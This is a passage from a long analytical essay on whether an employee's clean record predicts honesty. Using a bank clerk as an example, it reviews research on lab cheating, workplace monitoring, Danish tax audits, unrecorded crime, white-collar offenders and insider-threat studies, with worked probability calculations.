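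| Money in the wallet | Wallets whose owner heard from the staff |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

A fuller wallet is more tempting, but losing it also hurts the owner more, and keeping it feels more like theft. Becker's calculation could include both as deterrents, but then the model no longer predicts whether raising the stakes will increase dishonesty. That depends on how quickly the deterrents grow, which the bank would have to find out.

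### Fabricated and unreliable results

Some research on dishonesty has turned out to be unsound. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted a well-known 2012 paper that had reported that people give more honest information if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Data Colada had presented evidence of fabricated data in one of the paper's experiments. *Psychological Science* retracted two more papers on dishonesty in 2023.

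The problem extends beyond fraud. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 results from 99 of the articles behind Gerlach and colleagues' meta-analysis. He estimated that only about 38% of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. Other researchers had already failed to reproduce the effect of signing first and a much-cited finding that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments.

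The manager should therefore not expect much from an honesty pledge. The finding that most people lie less than they could is better supported, because it rests on reports from tens of thousands of people in 90 studies, and well under a tenth of those reports came from papers that share an author with the retracted work. The effect of rewards is less certain, since the studies disagree and many were small.

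### Changing the checks on real workers

The best evidence on how the risk of detection affects cheating comes from workplaces and tax offices where that risk changed, because nobody loses a job for lying in a laboratory.

Daniel Nagin, who had run the student survey on drink-driving and theft, later ran an experiment with three economists at a company that raised money by telephone. Callers earned more if they reported more people as willing to give, so they could gain by reporting refusals as successes. The company called back some of the people reported as willing to check. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor varied how much of this checking callers could see, while the company continued to measure how many reports were false.

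A significant share of callers made more false reports when the company seemed to be checking less, as Becker's model predicts. Another substantial group did not respond to the change. Callers who thought the company treated its staff unfairly were more likely to take advantage of the looser checks. This is close to the manager's situation, because the same people did the same job under looser checks. Under tight checks, the callers who responded and those who did not could have had equally clean records.

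The call-centre result fits Wikström's theory better than the claim that settings decide everything, since nearly all the callers should then have responded. It also fits better than the claim that only lasting differences in self-control matter, which makes it hard to explain why the response varied with callers' opinion of their employer. But a caller may have resented the company because he was already cheating and needed an excuse, so we can't be sure that unfair treatment caused the cheating.

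*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports another call-centre experiment, in which over 80 workers made more than 6,500 calls to donors. It varied the gain from cheating by comparing a fixed wage with pay that depended on how a worker performed relative to colleagues. The competitive scheme raised productivity but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. Unlike in the die-roll studies, the gain clearly mattered here, perhaps because workers were competing with one another as well as earning money.

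Restaurant staff have long found ways to steal, for example by cancelling a bill after the customer has paid in cash. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants owned by five firms that introduced software to detect suspicious patterns in sales records. The firms adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with others that didn't yet. Theft fell and productivity rose. Washington University in St. Louis, where Pierce worked, put the increase in revenue at about 7%.

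*Cleaning House* attributes most of the improvement to changed behaviour by staff who remained, rather than to the departure of a few incurable thieves. Many people who had stolen under weak checks therefore stopped under stronger ones, and a record that began after the software arrived would make them look honest. The study is limited because the firms chose to buy the software, and because the software can't count thefts it doesn't detect, so some staff may have found other methods. But the rise in revenue suggests that most of the improvement was real.

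### Danish tax returns

The tax system lets researchers study detection among ordinary people with substantial sums at stake. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half.

Employers, banks and other third parties report most income to the tax authority, so a false return about that income is easy to spot. In an earlier version of the study, Kleven and colleagues estimated that people evaded tax on 0.3% of this income and 37% of the income that only they reported. Income reported by third parties made up 95% of the total, so people evaded tax on only about 2% of their income overall. About 87% of that evasion involved the 5% of income that nobody else had reported.

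*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low 2% rate mostly to the difficulty of cheating rather than to Danes' honesty. Like the clerk's months in the vault, an employee's spotless tax record is therefore little evidence of whether she would cheat if she became self-employed.

Part of the gap between 0.3% and 37% may come from differences between people, since those willing to evade tax may prefer work that makes it possible. The researchers also varied the risk directly. The year after the audits, the authority sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters warning of a coming audit. Kleven and colleagues found that people who received a letter declared more of the income that only they could report, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. Being audited the year before also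 led people to declare more. These results support Becker's view of detection, because the letters changed only how likely people thought an audit was.

Taxpayers responded less to the gain from evasion than to the risk of detection. A higher tax rate makes each hidden krone more profitable, but it increased evasion only a little. Most of the evidence in this section also shows that the risk of exposure changes behaviour more reliably than the size of the reward does. The 37% is a share of income, so it does not measure how many people cheated. Some people probably hid most of what they could while others hid nothing.

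### Beyond $50

The $5,000 invoice in the clerk's example is worth 100 times as much as the most profitable lie in Abeler and colleagues' collection, and a $500,000 account she could empty would be worth 10,000 times as much. People in the laboratory studies lied about as much for $50 as for a few cents, but nobody has tested whether that pattern holds for sums this large. The studies can't rule out that people who would never lie for $50 would do so to pay off a mortgage.

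Kajackaite and Gneezy's results suggest that $50 may be too small to reveal who would cheat for a larger reward. If each person has a fixed threshold for lying, a large enough reward will exceed it for some people. Suppose one clerk in 200 would steal only for a life-changing sum. An experiment with 200 participants would probably include such a person, but she would report her die roll honestly. A bank with 50,000 clerks would have about 250 such clerks.

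There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Stealing $500,000 does more harm than exaggerating a die roll, is much harder to excuse and can lead to prison. Someone who rounds a four up to a five may be appalled by embezzlement. The two acts differ in kind as well as size, and differences in kind also mattered in the Character Education Inquiry.

This uncertainty gives the manager another reason to let the clerk sign alone only for small sums. If the limit is a few hundred dollars, a single theft would bring her little more than the sums researchers have tested. He would also need a limit on the monthly total, because she could steal a large sum through 50 small false invoices. She should also know that somebody else checks her payments, since the Danish taxpayers responded to the risk stated in their letters.

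## What a clean official record leaves out

The Danish tax authority could measure evasion because it audited people at random. No police force investigates people at random, so a criminal record contains only the offences that somebody noticed and pursued. If the clerk has committed offences, the manager's criminal-record check will show only a small part of them.

### From an offence to a conviction

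Before an offence can lead to a conviction, a victim or witness has to notice and report it. The police then have to record it as a crime and find enough evidence to charge someone, and a court has to convict. Official bodies in England and Wales publish figures for most of these steps.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people about crimes they experienced in the past year, including those they never reported. *Crime in England and Wales* (Office for National Statistics, 2026) uses the survey to estimate that there were 9.6 million incidents in the year to March 2026. Nobody knows how many crimes victims failed to notice. The survey also excludes crimes against businesses, so it would not count a clerk's theft from her bank.

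| Step | Share that gets through | Left from 100 offences that victims noticed |
|---|---|---|
| The victim or someone else tells the police | 36% | 36 |
| The police record a crime | 94.8% | 34 |
| The police charge or summons a suspect | 7.3% | 2.5 |
| A court convicts | 81.9% | 2 |

The first figure comes from the survey and leaves out fraud and computer misuse. The second is an estimate for 2023–25 by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, in *How effectively do the police record crime?* The equivalent figure was 80.5% in 2014, and the police still fail to record about 285,000 reported crimes a year. The third covers offences with a direct victim and comes from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). It is slightly higher for theft, at 9.1%, although the police closed 69.4% of theft cases without identifying a suspect. The last is the Crown Prosecution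 Service (CPS) conviction rate for January to March 2026, which the CPS describes as management information, not an official statistic.

The right-hand column is only a rough guide, because it comes from multiplying figures that cover different things. The survey leaves out shops, while the police figures include shoplifting. The CPS counts defendants, and one defendant may be charged with several offences. The police were still investigating 6.9% of the offences at the end of the year, and they settled others out of court with a caution or another penalty. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice System Statistics Quarterly* (2026) advises against dividing its own convictions by its own prosecutions, partly because the two can fall in different years. But even if the true figure were three times as high, 94 of every 100 offences that victims noticed would still lead to no conviction.

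The chance of a charge also changes over time. According to the Home Office, the share of victim-based offences that led to a charge fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, and later rose to 7.3%. A clean record from the early 2020s is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than one from the mid-2010s.

### Asking people what they have done

Researchers can study crime without relying on police and court records by asking people what they have done. In 1947 James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle published the answers of about 1,700 adults, mostly from the New York area, to a questionnaire listing 49 offences. Nearly all admitted at least one, and 64% of the men and 29% of the women admitted a felony, the more serious class of crime in American law. The sample was not random, but the results made it hard to maintain that lawbreakers were a small and separate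 group. In the 1950s James Short and Ivan Nye developed a standard questionnaire of this kind for high school students.

Researchers can estimate how much a record misses by comparing people's admitted offences with their convictions. The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development has both for 411 boys from a working-class part of South London, whom it has followed since 1961–62, when they were 8 or 9. Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe (2023), in *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents*, compared the two sources for burglary, vehicle theft, theft from vehicles, shoplifting and vandalism. Between the ages of 10 and 18, 64% of the boys admitted at least one of these offences and 23% had a conviction for one. They admitted 4,736 offences and had 209 convictions.

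*Self-Reported and Official Offending from Age 10 to Age 56* covers eight offences in the same study over a longer period. It reports that 94% of the men admitted at least one of them, while 31% had been convicted of one. *Scaling up from convictions to self-reported offending*, by Theobald, Farrington and colleagues, makes the same comparison for theft and violence among 506 boys in Pittsburgh.

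| Study | Ages | Admitted offences per conviction | Admitted offenders with no conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, five offences | 10–18 | 24 | 51% (none for any crime by age 26) |
| London, eight offences | Five periods up to 47 | 38 | About two-thirds |
| Pittsburgh, theft and violence | 13–24 | 22 | 46% |

A clean record is better at ruling out frequent offenders than occasional ones. Of the London boys who admitted one to three offences, 75% had no conviction by age 26, compared with 12% of those who admitted 30 or more.

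Farrington and colleagues found that boys who offended were more likely to escape conviction if they did well at school, took few risks, had parents without convictions and came from families that had not separated. This held even after allowing for the number and seriousness of their offences. They suggest that some parents may persuade the authorities to be lenient. Whatever the reason, an employer would take a good school report as a sign of honesty, but it is also a sign that someone who did offend was less likely to be convicted.

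Race may also affect whether an offender is convicted. In Pittsburgh, 62% of the African American boys who admitted offences had a conviction, compared with 42% of the white boys. Differences in what the boys had done may explain part of the gap. If the rest reflects differences in how the police and courts treated them, a clean record is stronger evidence of good conduct for an African American applicant than for a white one.

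### Whether people tell the truth

People may hide or forget their offences. Of the London boys, 141 denied all five offences, but eight of them had been convicted of one. Farrington and colleagues checked the court reports and found that three of the eight had some excuse for saying no. One had only been a passenger in a stolen vehicle, one had broken up a fence at a pop festival for firewood, and one had cut the string on some hay bales. The other five, or 3.5% of those who denied everything, should have said yes.

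That apparently low rate of concealment comes from a check that works only for offences the courts already knew about. A boy who had never been in court had more to lose by confessing. There is also reason to doubt the adult interviews. In the two periods that Farrington and colleagues examined, at ages 27–32 and 42–47, 2.3% of the men admitted a burglary and 2.8% had a conviction for one. Each percentage represents about 10 men, but admissions should exceed convictions, as they did by a wide margin in the teenage years. Adults with jobs and families may be less candid than schoolboys.

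Self-reports can also exaggerate. Some boys may boast, and one who says he has shoplifted 100 times is guessing. The questions also pick up acts that would never have gone to court. Shoplifting made up 2,130 of the 4,736 offences the London boys admitted, and stealing a bar of chocolate counted the same as stealing a coat. There were about 55 admissions per conviction for the three minor offences, but nine for burglary and vehicle theft. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone worried about serious theft, and it still means a boy could expect to get away with eight burglaries or vehicle thefts for each one that led to a conviction.

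### The clerk's record when the bank misses most thefts

If opportunists steal with probability 0.05 a month and every theft goes on the record, 100 clean months lower the manager's estimate that a clerk is an opportunist from 10% to about 0.07%. If only one theft in five goes on the record, an opportunist's chance of a recorded theft in any month is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. More than a third of opportunists would still have clean records after 100 months, and the manager's estimate would fall only to about 3.9%. A typical opportunist with a clean record would have stolen about four times.

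A rate of one in five is too high if the manager relies on a criminal-record check. The official figures above suggest a rate closer to one in 50 for ordinary crimes, which earlier gave him an estimate of about 9.1%. The rate should be higher for the bank's own books, but how much higher depends on how often fraud at work goes undetected.

The calculation also assumes that all opportunists are equally easy to catch, which the London results give reason to doubt. Suppose half of them are careless and the bank records two of every five of their thefts, while the other half are so careful that it records none. The average is still one in five. But all the careful ones keep clean records, along with 13% of the careless ones, so the manager's estimate falls only to 5.9%. About 88% of the opportunists with clean records are the careful kind. More clean months would screen out the remaining careless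 ones, but his estimate would never fall below about 5.3%.

### How many clean years it takes

Records still give some information about future offending, and the best evidence comes from people who already have one. Their risk of a new offence is highest soon after the last one and falls with each year without another. In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism*, Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway (2006) examined whether this risk ever falls to the level of people with no record, in a group of young men born in Philadelphia in 1958. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the gap narrowed greatly and the two groups' risks became similar after six to seven years, but never quite matched.

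Kurlychek and colleagues then used police contacts for people born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin, and found little or no distinguishable difference after about seven years.

In 2009 Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura studied a much larger group, people in New York State whose first arrest was in 1980. They measured how long it took for the risk of another arrest to fall to that of the general population of the same age. For people first arrested at 18, it took about 7.7 years for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. The general population includes people with arrest records, so this is an easier standard than matching people who have never been arrested.

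The risk can fall in this way even if nobody changes. Suppose half the people with a recent conviction still commit crimes and have a 30% chance of a new conviction each year, while the other half have stopped and have a 2% chance, the same as people with no record.

| Years without a new conviction | Chance of a new conviction in the next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 9.5% |
| 7 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2.9% |
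| Never had a conviction | 2% |

Each year, 30% of active offenders get a new conviction and drop out of the group with clean years. After seven years, active offenders make up about 9% of those who remain. In reality, their share falls faster because many people also stop offending as they get older, find work or marry.

All of this depends on people having had ordinary opportunities to offend during their clean years. The people in these studies had neighbours with cars, shops to steal from and evenings with nobody watching. Suppose the same group had spent the seven years under supervision so close that it removed nine-tenths of their chances to offend. Only 3% of the active half would lose their clean records each year. After seven years, the active people would still make up about 45% of those with clean records. When the supervision ended, the chance of a new conviction in the next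 year would be about 15%, almost what it was at the start.

### Doubts about the seven-year figure

These studies compare arrests and convictions, not offences. If the police watch people with records more closely, the studies overstate how long the extra risk lasts, but if experienced offenders get better at avoiding arrest, the studies understate it. Someone who dies, moves to another state or spends years in prison may also look like someone who has stopped offending, unless the researchers can detect these absences and allow for them.

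Finding no distinguishable difference also means less in a small group, where chance can hide a real gap. The Cambridge study suggests that some gap can last a long time. Farrington and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which men who had gone 15 years without a conviction still had a 19% chance of another. About 256 of the London men had no conviction by age 26, and 26 of them (10%) were first convicted by age 61. The two figures cover different ages and lengths of time, but they don't suggest that the former offenders' risk had fallen to that of the men with no earlier conviction.

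Bushway, Nieuwbeerta and Blokland (2011) found in Dutch records that young people with a single conviction took about 10 years to resemble people with none. Older first offenders took less time, while people with many convictions took more than 20 years or never reached that point.

Others question the comparison, since few jobs require an applicant to be as safe as someone who has never been in trouble. In the 2022 RAND report *Providing Another Chance*, Bushway and other colleagues argued that employers should estimate an applicant's risk as of the day of the background check, not the day of the conviction. Most people with a conviction never get another, and those who have gone several years without one are less risky than they seemed when they were convicted.

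The clerk has gone more than eight years without a recorded theft, longer than the seven in Philadelphia and Racine, but she worked all that time beside a colleague who held the other key. Suppose another applicant was convicted of shoplifting at 18 and has since run a shop till alone for 100 months. The manager might start by assuming that half of applicants like him are opportunists, who would steal from the till one month in 20, and that the shop's owner would notice half the thefts. If the owner has noticed none in 100 months, the chance that this applicant is an opportunist falls to about 7.4%. For the clerk, whose colleague left her no chance to steal, it stays at the 10% the manager started with.

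## White-collar offenders and the opportunities of a job

Criminologists long built their theories on people caught for crimes such as shoplifting, because they took their cases from the police, courts and prisons. They therefore traced crime to poverty and to the slums and broken families that went with it. In December 1939 the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland told a meeting of his colleagues that these cases had misled them. In *White-Collar Criminality*, the printed version of his address, Sutherland (1940) wrote that fewer than 2% of the people sent to prison each year came from the upper class. He argued that respected business and professional people also commit a great deal of crime through their occupations, and that it seldom reaches a criminal court.

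Sutherland offered several examples as illustrations rather than proof. One officer of a grocery chain embezzled $600,000 in a year, six times what the chain lost annually in 500 burglaries and robberies. Of a series of embezzlements known to a company that insured employers against such losses, 90% were never prosecuted, because a trial would have made it harder to recover the money. Several Chicago banks gave lie-detector tests to all their staff. The results indicated that 20% had stolen bank property, and confessions supported almost all of these results.

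That last figure is twice the share of opportunists that the clerk's manager assumes. It may not be typical, since a bank that has noticed losses is more likely to test everybody, and "bank property" could mean something as minor as a box of pens.

Sutherland also claimed, without giving data on anyone's childhood, that white-collar offenders had seldom been problem children and that they learned their crimes at work. In his account, a young person from a good home leaves college with some ideals and happens to join a firm where everybody pads the accounts. If he was right, the manager would learn very little from the clerk's school reports and a lot from the habits of the department she is about to join.

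### Cressey's embezzlers

Donald Cressey began his research under Sutherland's direction. Over two years he held long and repeated interviews with about 125 people in prisons in Illinois, California and Indiana who had stolen money entrusted to them. He included only those who had taken their jobs in good faith, not in order to steal, so they were the kind of employee the manager worries about.

In *Other People's Money* (1953), Cressey described three steps that he thought every embezzlement required. The employee has a financial problem, such as a gambling debt, that he feels unable to share with anyone. He realises that his job would let him solve it in secret. He then finds a way to justify the theft while still seeing himself as trustworthy, most often by telling himself that he is only borrowing the money. In Cressey's account, this justification comes before the theft and helps make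 it possible.

Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, tested Sutherland's idea that offenders learn their methods from other offenders, and rejected it for embezzlement. The prisoners he studied had used the ordinary skills of their jobs to steal or to hide a theft. An accountant told him that accounting schools teach students how to embezzle by teaching them how to detect it. All but one of the prisoners said that anybody in the same job could have stolen as easily.

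Cressey also asked the prisoners, in at least four ways, where they got the idea that taking the money could be acceptable. In at least 80% of cases, neither he nor the prisoner could name a source. He concluded that people pick up such ideas from the general culture, for example the saying "business is business". A clerk could therefore acquire a justification without meeting a dishonest colleague.

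### What prisoners cannot show

Cressey revised his explanation whenever a case contradicted it, until it fitted all of them. However, he did not compare the prisoners with employees who had the same kind of problem and did not steal. Suppose that 1,000 employees control their firms' money, 200 of them have a secret debt, and ten of those 200 are the only ones who steal. Every embezzler would tell an interviewer about a secret debt, yet 95% of the employees with secret debts did not steal. Interviews with the embezzlers alone would not reveal this, because their accounts would be the same if all 200 had stolen.

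A sample of prisoners also includes only those whose employers noticed the theft and went to the police. They told their stories after their arrest, when "I was only borrowing it" was a useful defence, so it is hard to know whether they thought of the phrase before the theft or afterwards. Even the evidence that they took their posts in good faith comes partly from them.

In *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, Klenowski and Copes (2013) repeated Cressey's study with 25 men in American federal prisons. About half mentioned no problem they had been unable to share. There was strong evidence that the men had used justifications, but like Cressey's, it came from offenders' recollections.

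### Offenders in the federal courts

Researchers at Yale assembled a larger sample, taking up to 30 people convicted of each of eight economic offences in each of seven federal court districts between 1976 and 1978, and adding every securities and antitrust offender in the country. (Antitrust offences include fixing prices with competitors.) Weisburd, Wheeler, Waring and Bode reported in *Crimes of the Middle Classes* (1991) that most held positions near the middle of society, so the business leaders Sutherland wrote about were a minority even in this sample. *White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1993) gives the details by offence.

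| Offence | Owned a business or were officers of one | Used their occupation in the crime | Had an earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 71% | 100% | 8% |
| Securities fraud | 68% | 97% | 25% |
| Bank embezzlement | 16% | 95% | 22% |
| False claims | 16% | 54% | 45% |
| Mail fraud | 28% | 50% | 41% |
| Credit fraud | 32% | 48% | 46% |
| Bribery | 37% | 18% | 18% |
| Tax fraud | 33% | 15% | 37% |

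Between 8% and 25% of offenders had an earlier conviction in the three offences that nearly always involved the offender's job. In the next three offences, over 40% did. This pattern would appear if good jobs drew honest people into crime, but also if employers turned away applicants with convictions. Someone whom a bank refuses to hire can't embezzle from it, though he can still lie on a loan application. The low conviction rates in the job-related offences therefore partly reflect who could get the jobs.

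More than 40% of the whole sample had an earlier arrest, and more than a quarter had at least two. Weisburd and colleagues then obtained the FBI's arrest records, which covered more than ten years after the original convictions, and counted 48.3% of the offenders as repeat offenders. About a third of these, or roughly 16% of the sample, had six or more arrests. These percentages are approximate because the FBI had no record to supply for about 30% of the sample, partly because it had removed the files of older and dead offenders.

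To find out why people with a single arrest had offended, the researchers read the reports that probation officers had written for the sentencing judges. They distinguished two main groups, "crisis responders", who broke the law under financial or personal distress, and "opportunity takers", who came across a particular chance to gain. Many opportunity takers excused what they did as normal business practice. In both groups the crime looked like an aberration in a conventional life. Repeat offenders fell mostly into two other groups. "Opportunity seekers" generally had a few arrests each. "Deviance seekers", who included most of those with the longest records, led unstable lives and committed many other crimes besides fraud.

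The boundary between the first two groups and the opportunity seekers is uncertain. Opportunity seekers also told the court that a crisis or a special chance had led them astray, though probation officers generally found part of the story unconvincing. A defendant awaiting sentence has a strong incentive to present his crime as his only one. A single arrest doesn't prove that it was, because, as Weisburd and colleagues point out, a land fraud that runs for years may lead to only one arrest, and prosecutors may sue instead of bringing charges.

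They also found that offenders with more serious earlier records and those with less serious ones differed in their risk of another arrest mainly during the first 60 to 80 months. After that the gap was too small to detect, much as Kurlychek and colleagues found for ordinary offenders after about seven years. Weisburd and Waring's 2001 book, which has the same title as the 1993 report, again emphasised that many white-collar offenders had been in trouble with the law numerous times.

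### The largest frauds that examiners see

More recent figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people in 143 countries and territories committed against the organisations they worked for. As far as the examiners knew, 88% of the offenders had never been charged with fraud, 6% had been charged but not convicted, and 4% had been convicted.

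The 4% alone cannot show whether an old fraud conviction matters, because that depends on how many employees have one, which the survey does not cover. If 1% of the workforce does, people with a conviction commit fraud at about four times the rate of everyone else. Yet a firm that hired none of them would still suffer 96% of its frauds. In that case a conviction would be a real warning, but a clean record would give only slight reassurance.

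| Offender | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year with the organisation | 10% | $50,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |

The clerk, with more than eight years' service, would fall in the third row. Long service did not prevent these frauds, and the longest-serving offenders took the most. We can't tell from this whether long-serving staff are more likely to commit fraud, because we don't know how many honest employees had served as long. People who stay also tend to be promoted, so losses may rise with service largely because they rise with rank. Either way, the bank stands to lose more when it wrongly trusts a long-serving employee.

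Fraud also takes time to come to light. The typical case in the survey had lasted 12 months, and the median was eight months for ordinary employees and 23 months for owners and executives. An executive who is 18 months into a fraud may still have a clean record. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases. Requiring a second key-holder to open a vault does not prevent theft if the two collude.

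The survey covers only detected frauds, and each examiner described the largest one he or she had investigated in the period. It therefore probably exaggerates both the usual loss and the part senior people play.

### Comparing offenders with their colleagues

Gottfredson and Hirschi, who trace all crime to low self-control, thought that white-collar offenders differed little from other offenders. Their evidence included national arrest figures for fraud and embezzlement, which seemed to vary with age much as arrests for other crimes did. They expected such crime to be relatively rare among people in good jobs, because people with little self-control seldom have the persistence and punctuality that those jobs require. The criminologist Darrell Steffensmeier objected in 1989 that most people arrested for fraud had done things like passing bad cheques, which doesn't require a job.

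Each side can find support in the federal sample. The deviance seekers, with their long and varied records, are what Gottfredson and Hirschi would predict. But the average antitrust offender was 53 and the average tax offender 47, well past the teenage years when offending is most common. The most likely reason for the antitrust figure is that people cannot fix prices until they are in a position to set them, which favours the view that misconduct follows opportunity.

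A more direct test is to compare offenders with people in responsible jobs who have no conviction. In 1993 Judith Collins and Frank Schmidt gave personality and integrity tests to 365 people in federal prisons for white-collar offences and to 344 people in positions of authority. The prisoners scored as markedly less responsible and dependable, and less concerned with rules. In Germany, Gerhard Blickle and colleagues (2006) compared 76 convicted offenders who had held high-ranking posts with 150 working managers. The offenders were more devoted to pleasure, more narcissistic and weaker in self-control. After the researchers adjusted for people's wish to look good, the offenders also scored as *more* conscientious than the managers.

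The last result seems at odds with the first study, but people who have risen high in a firm have probably worked hard to get there, which would also explain why their files look good. Their diligence is a poor guide to what they will do with the money that comes with the promotion.

Both studies tested the offenders after conviction, and a trial and a prison sentence might well change how people describe themselves. Some of the managers may have been undetected offenders, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. On the other hand, careless offenders are easier to catch, so those in prison may be less dependable than those who have not been caught.

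Even a real difference might help the clerk's manager only a little. Suppose opportunists score, on average, one standard deviation lower than honest clerks on such a test, and the manager treats everybody who scores below the average opportunist as a risk. Half the opportunists would fail, and so would 16% of the honest clerks. His estimate of the chance that a clerk is an opportunist would rise from 10% to about 26% if the clerk failed, and fall to about 6% if the clerk passed. These figures assume that applicants answer as frankly as research volunteers do.

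### Whether the offender was ordinary

An embezzler with no previous record may have been an ordinary person until something went wrong, or may have been willing to steal all along and waited for a chance. A good part of the federal sample fits neither description, because these people had been in trouble with the law before the fraud.

The rest are harder to classify, but Cressey's cases are evidence against the idea that they had simply lacked a chance to steal. His prisoners had needed only the skills that came with their jobs, and he asked them why they had not stolen earlier. By his account, many had the opportunity before their troubles began. An employer who checked the books just before then would have correctly found that they had been honest while they had access to money.

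Piquero and Benson (2004), in an article also called *White-Collar Crime and Criminal Careers*, proposed a pattern of "punctuated situational offending" that would reconcile some of the evidence. In this pattern, people break the law a little in their teens, as many do, then live conventionally for years until a crisis or an opportunity at work leads them to offend again. This is a plausible explanation for the crisis responders. To test it, researchers would need to follow a large number of people from before they reached positions of trust, but the federal sample includes only people who had been convicted.

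The personality studies suggest instead that offenders differ from their colleagues in lasting traits. Both explanations could be true if a crisis leads mainly those who already bend rules easily to offend. A manager is more likely to notice the crisis than the trait. ACFE's examiners reported that 29% of their offenders had financial difficulties and 39% were living beyond their means, though hindsight must have made some of these signs seem clearer.

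Crises also make a clean record weaker evidence of future honesty, even when the clerk earned it under temptation. The earlier calculations assumed that an honest clerk stays honest for good, so one clean year with sole signature reduced the risk for the next year to about 0.7%. If instead, each year, one honest clerk in 100 runs into trouble that leads her to steal, the risk after one clean year is about 1.7%, and it never drops below 1% however many clean years follow. The bank would still need somebody to check a clerk's payments in her tenth year as sole signatory.

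## Whether background checks predict insider incidents

Employers with a lot to protect, such as banks, power companies and intelligence agencies, check people's pasts before trusting them. They hope to keep out insiders, people who would use legitimate access to an organisation to harm it. The best-known evidence on insiders' pasts comes from a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

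### Working backwards from 149 incidents

The researchers searched news reports, court databases and Secret Service files for incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former staff had misused an organisation's computer systems. They limited the search to sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government, and found 149 cases. They traced each case back from the damage to the point where the insider first had the idea, using police and court records and interviews with investigators and employers.

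*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covered 49 incidents of sabotage. Nearly all the saboteurs were men, 86% had technical jobs and 59% had already left the organisation. In 92% of cases a specific event triggered the sabotage, most often the loss of the job, a dispute with the employer or a demotion. One company told the graphic artist who had built its website that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day he logged in remotely and deleted parts of the site.

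*Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008), the project's report on government agencies, describes a different kind of insider. Of its 36 incidents, 21 were frauds. Half the insiders were women, and most did clerical or support work. In one case, a customer-service worker had limited authority to cancel bills. While a supervisor was on long sick leave, the worker got hold of the supervisor's password, and over 18 months he and two colleagues reduced or wiped out people's bills for a fee. The scheme cost the agency more than $3 million, though it recovered almost all of the money.

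The two reports differ largely because of how the researchers sorted the cases. The sabotage report left out anyone who mainly wanted money. Schneier (2005) pointed out in *Insider Threats* that a study of attacks on computer systems, rather than thefts that use them, is bound to find that most insiders want revenge.

The government cases are the better guide to the bank clerk. In 79% of them there was no sign that colleagues saw the insider as disgruntled, and 84% of the insiders had no recorded breach of the organisation's policies. If 95% of honest clerks have no recorded breach either, a clean file lowers the manager's estimate of the chance that the clerk is an opportunist from 10% to only about 8.9%.

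### Arrests among insiders and among everyone else

About 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, as had 31% of the government insiders. *Insider Risk Evaluation and Audit* (Shaw, Fischer and Rose, 2009) gives 27% for the project's banking cases. A figure of 38% is also cited, probably from the U.S. Secret Service and CERT (2008) report on technology and telecommunications firms.

Such figures do not necessarily show that insiders are unusual, because arrests are common in the United States. In 2012 Robert Brame and colleagues used a national survey of young people to estimate that between 30.2% and 41.4% had been arrested by age 23, leaving out minor traffic offences. The range allows for people who dropped out of the survey. It covers both sexes, and men are arrested more often than women. In a later paper, Brame's team put the share at about 38% for white men and 49% for black men.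 The saboteurs were 96% male and 32 years old on average, so 30% is no more than one would expect in a random group of American men.

This doesn't show that arrests are irrelevant. Banks and defence firms reject many applicants with criminal records, so the insiders' colleagues probably had fewer arrests than men in general. If only 10% of the colleagues had one, a rate of 30% among the insiders would make an arrest a real warning sign. But an employer who discovers damage may suspect the person with a record first, and prosecutors may be readier to charge him. The researchers found many of their cases through the courts, so this would have raised the share with arrests. The sample also had only 49 people, so by chance alone the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

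To find out whether background checks predict insider incidents, researchers would have to compare insiders who caused incidents with colleagues who started similar jobs at about the same time. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that, without controlled research, nobody knows whether people with all the warning signs from insider cases are much riskier than people with none.

The evidence on triggers has the same gap, as did Cressey's interviews with embezzlers. American employers lay off or dismiss well over 15 million people a year, and nearly all of them leave without sabotaging anything. A reader of Schneier's blog parodied the reasoning that someone who acts strangely must be a saboteur because saboteurs act strangely.

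### Screening 100,000 people

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 staff, of whom 20 will become insiders. A background check flags 30% of those 20 and 10% of everyone else. It flags 10,004 people, of whom six are future insiders, or about one in 1,667. The other 14 are among the 89,996 people it clears. The risk for people who pass is therefore about 0.016%, compared with 0.020% for the whole staff, so someone who passes is only slightly less likely to become an insider than the average employee.

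The table shows what happens if arrests are more common among the other staff. In each row, the check still flags six of the 20 insiders.

| Share of other staff with an arrest | People flagged | Risk among those flagged | Risk among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,004 | 0.060% | 0.016% |
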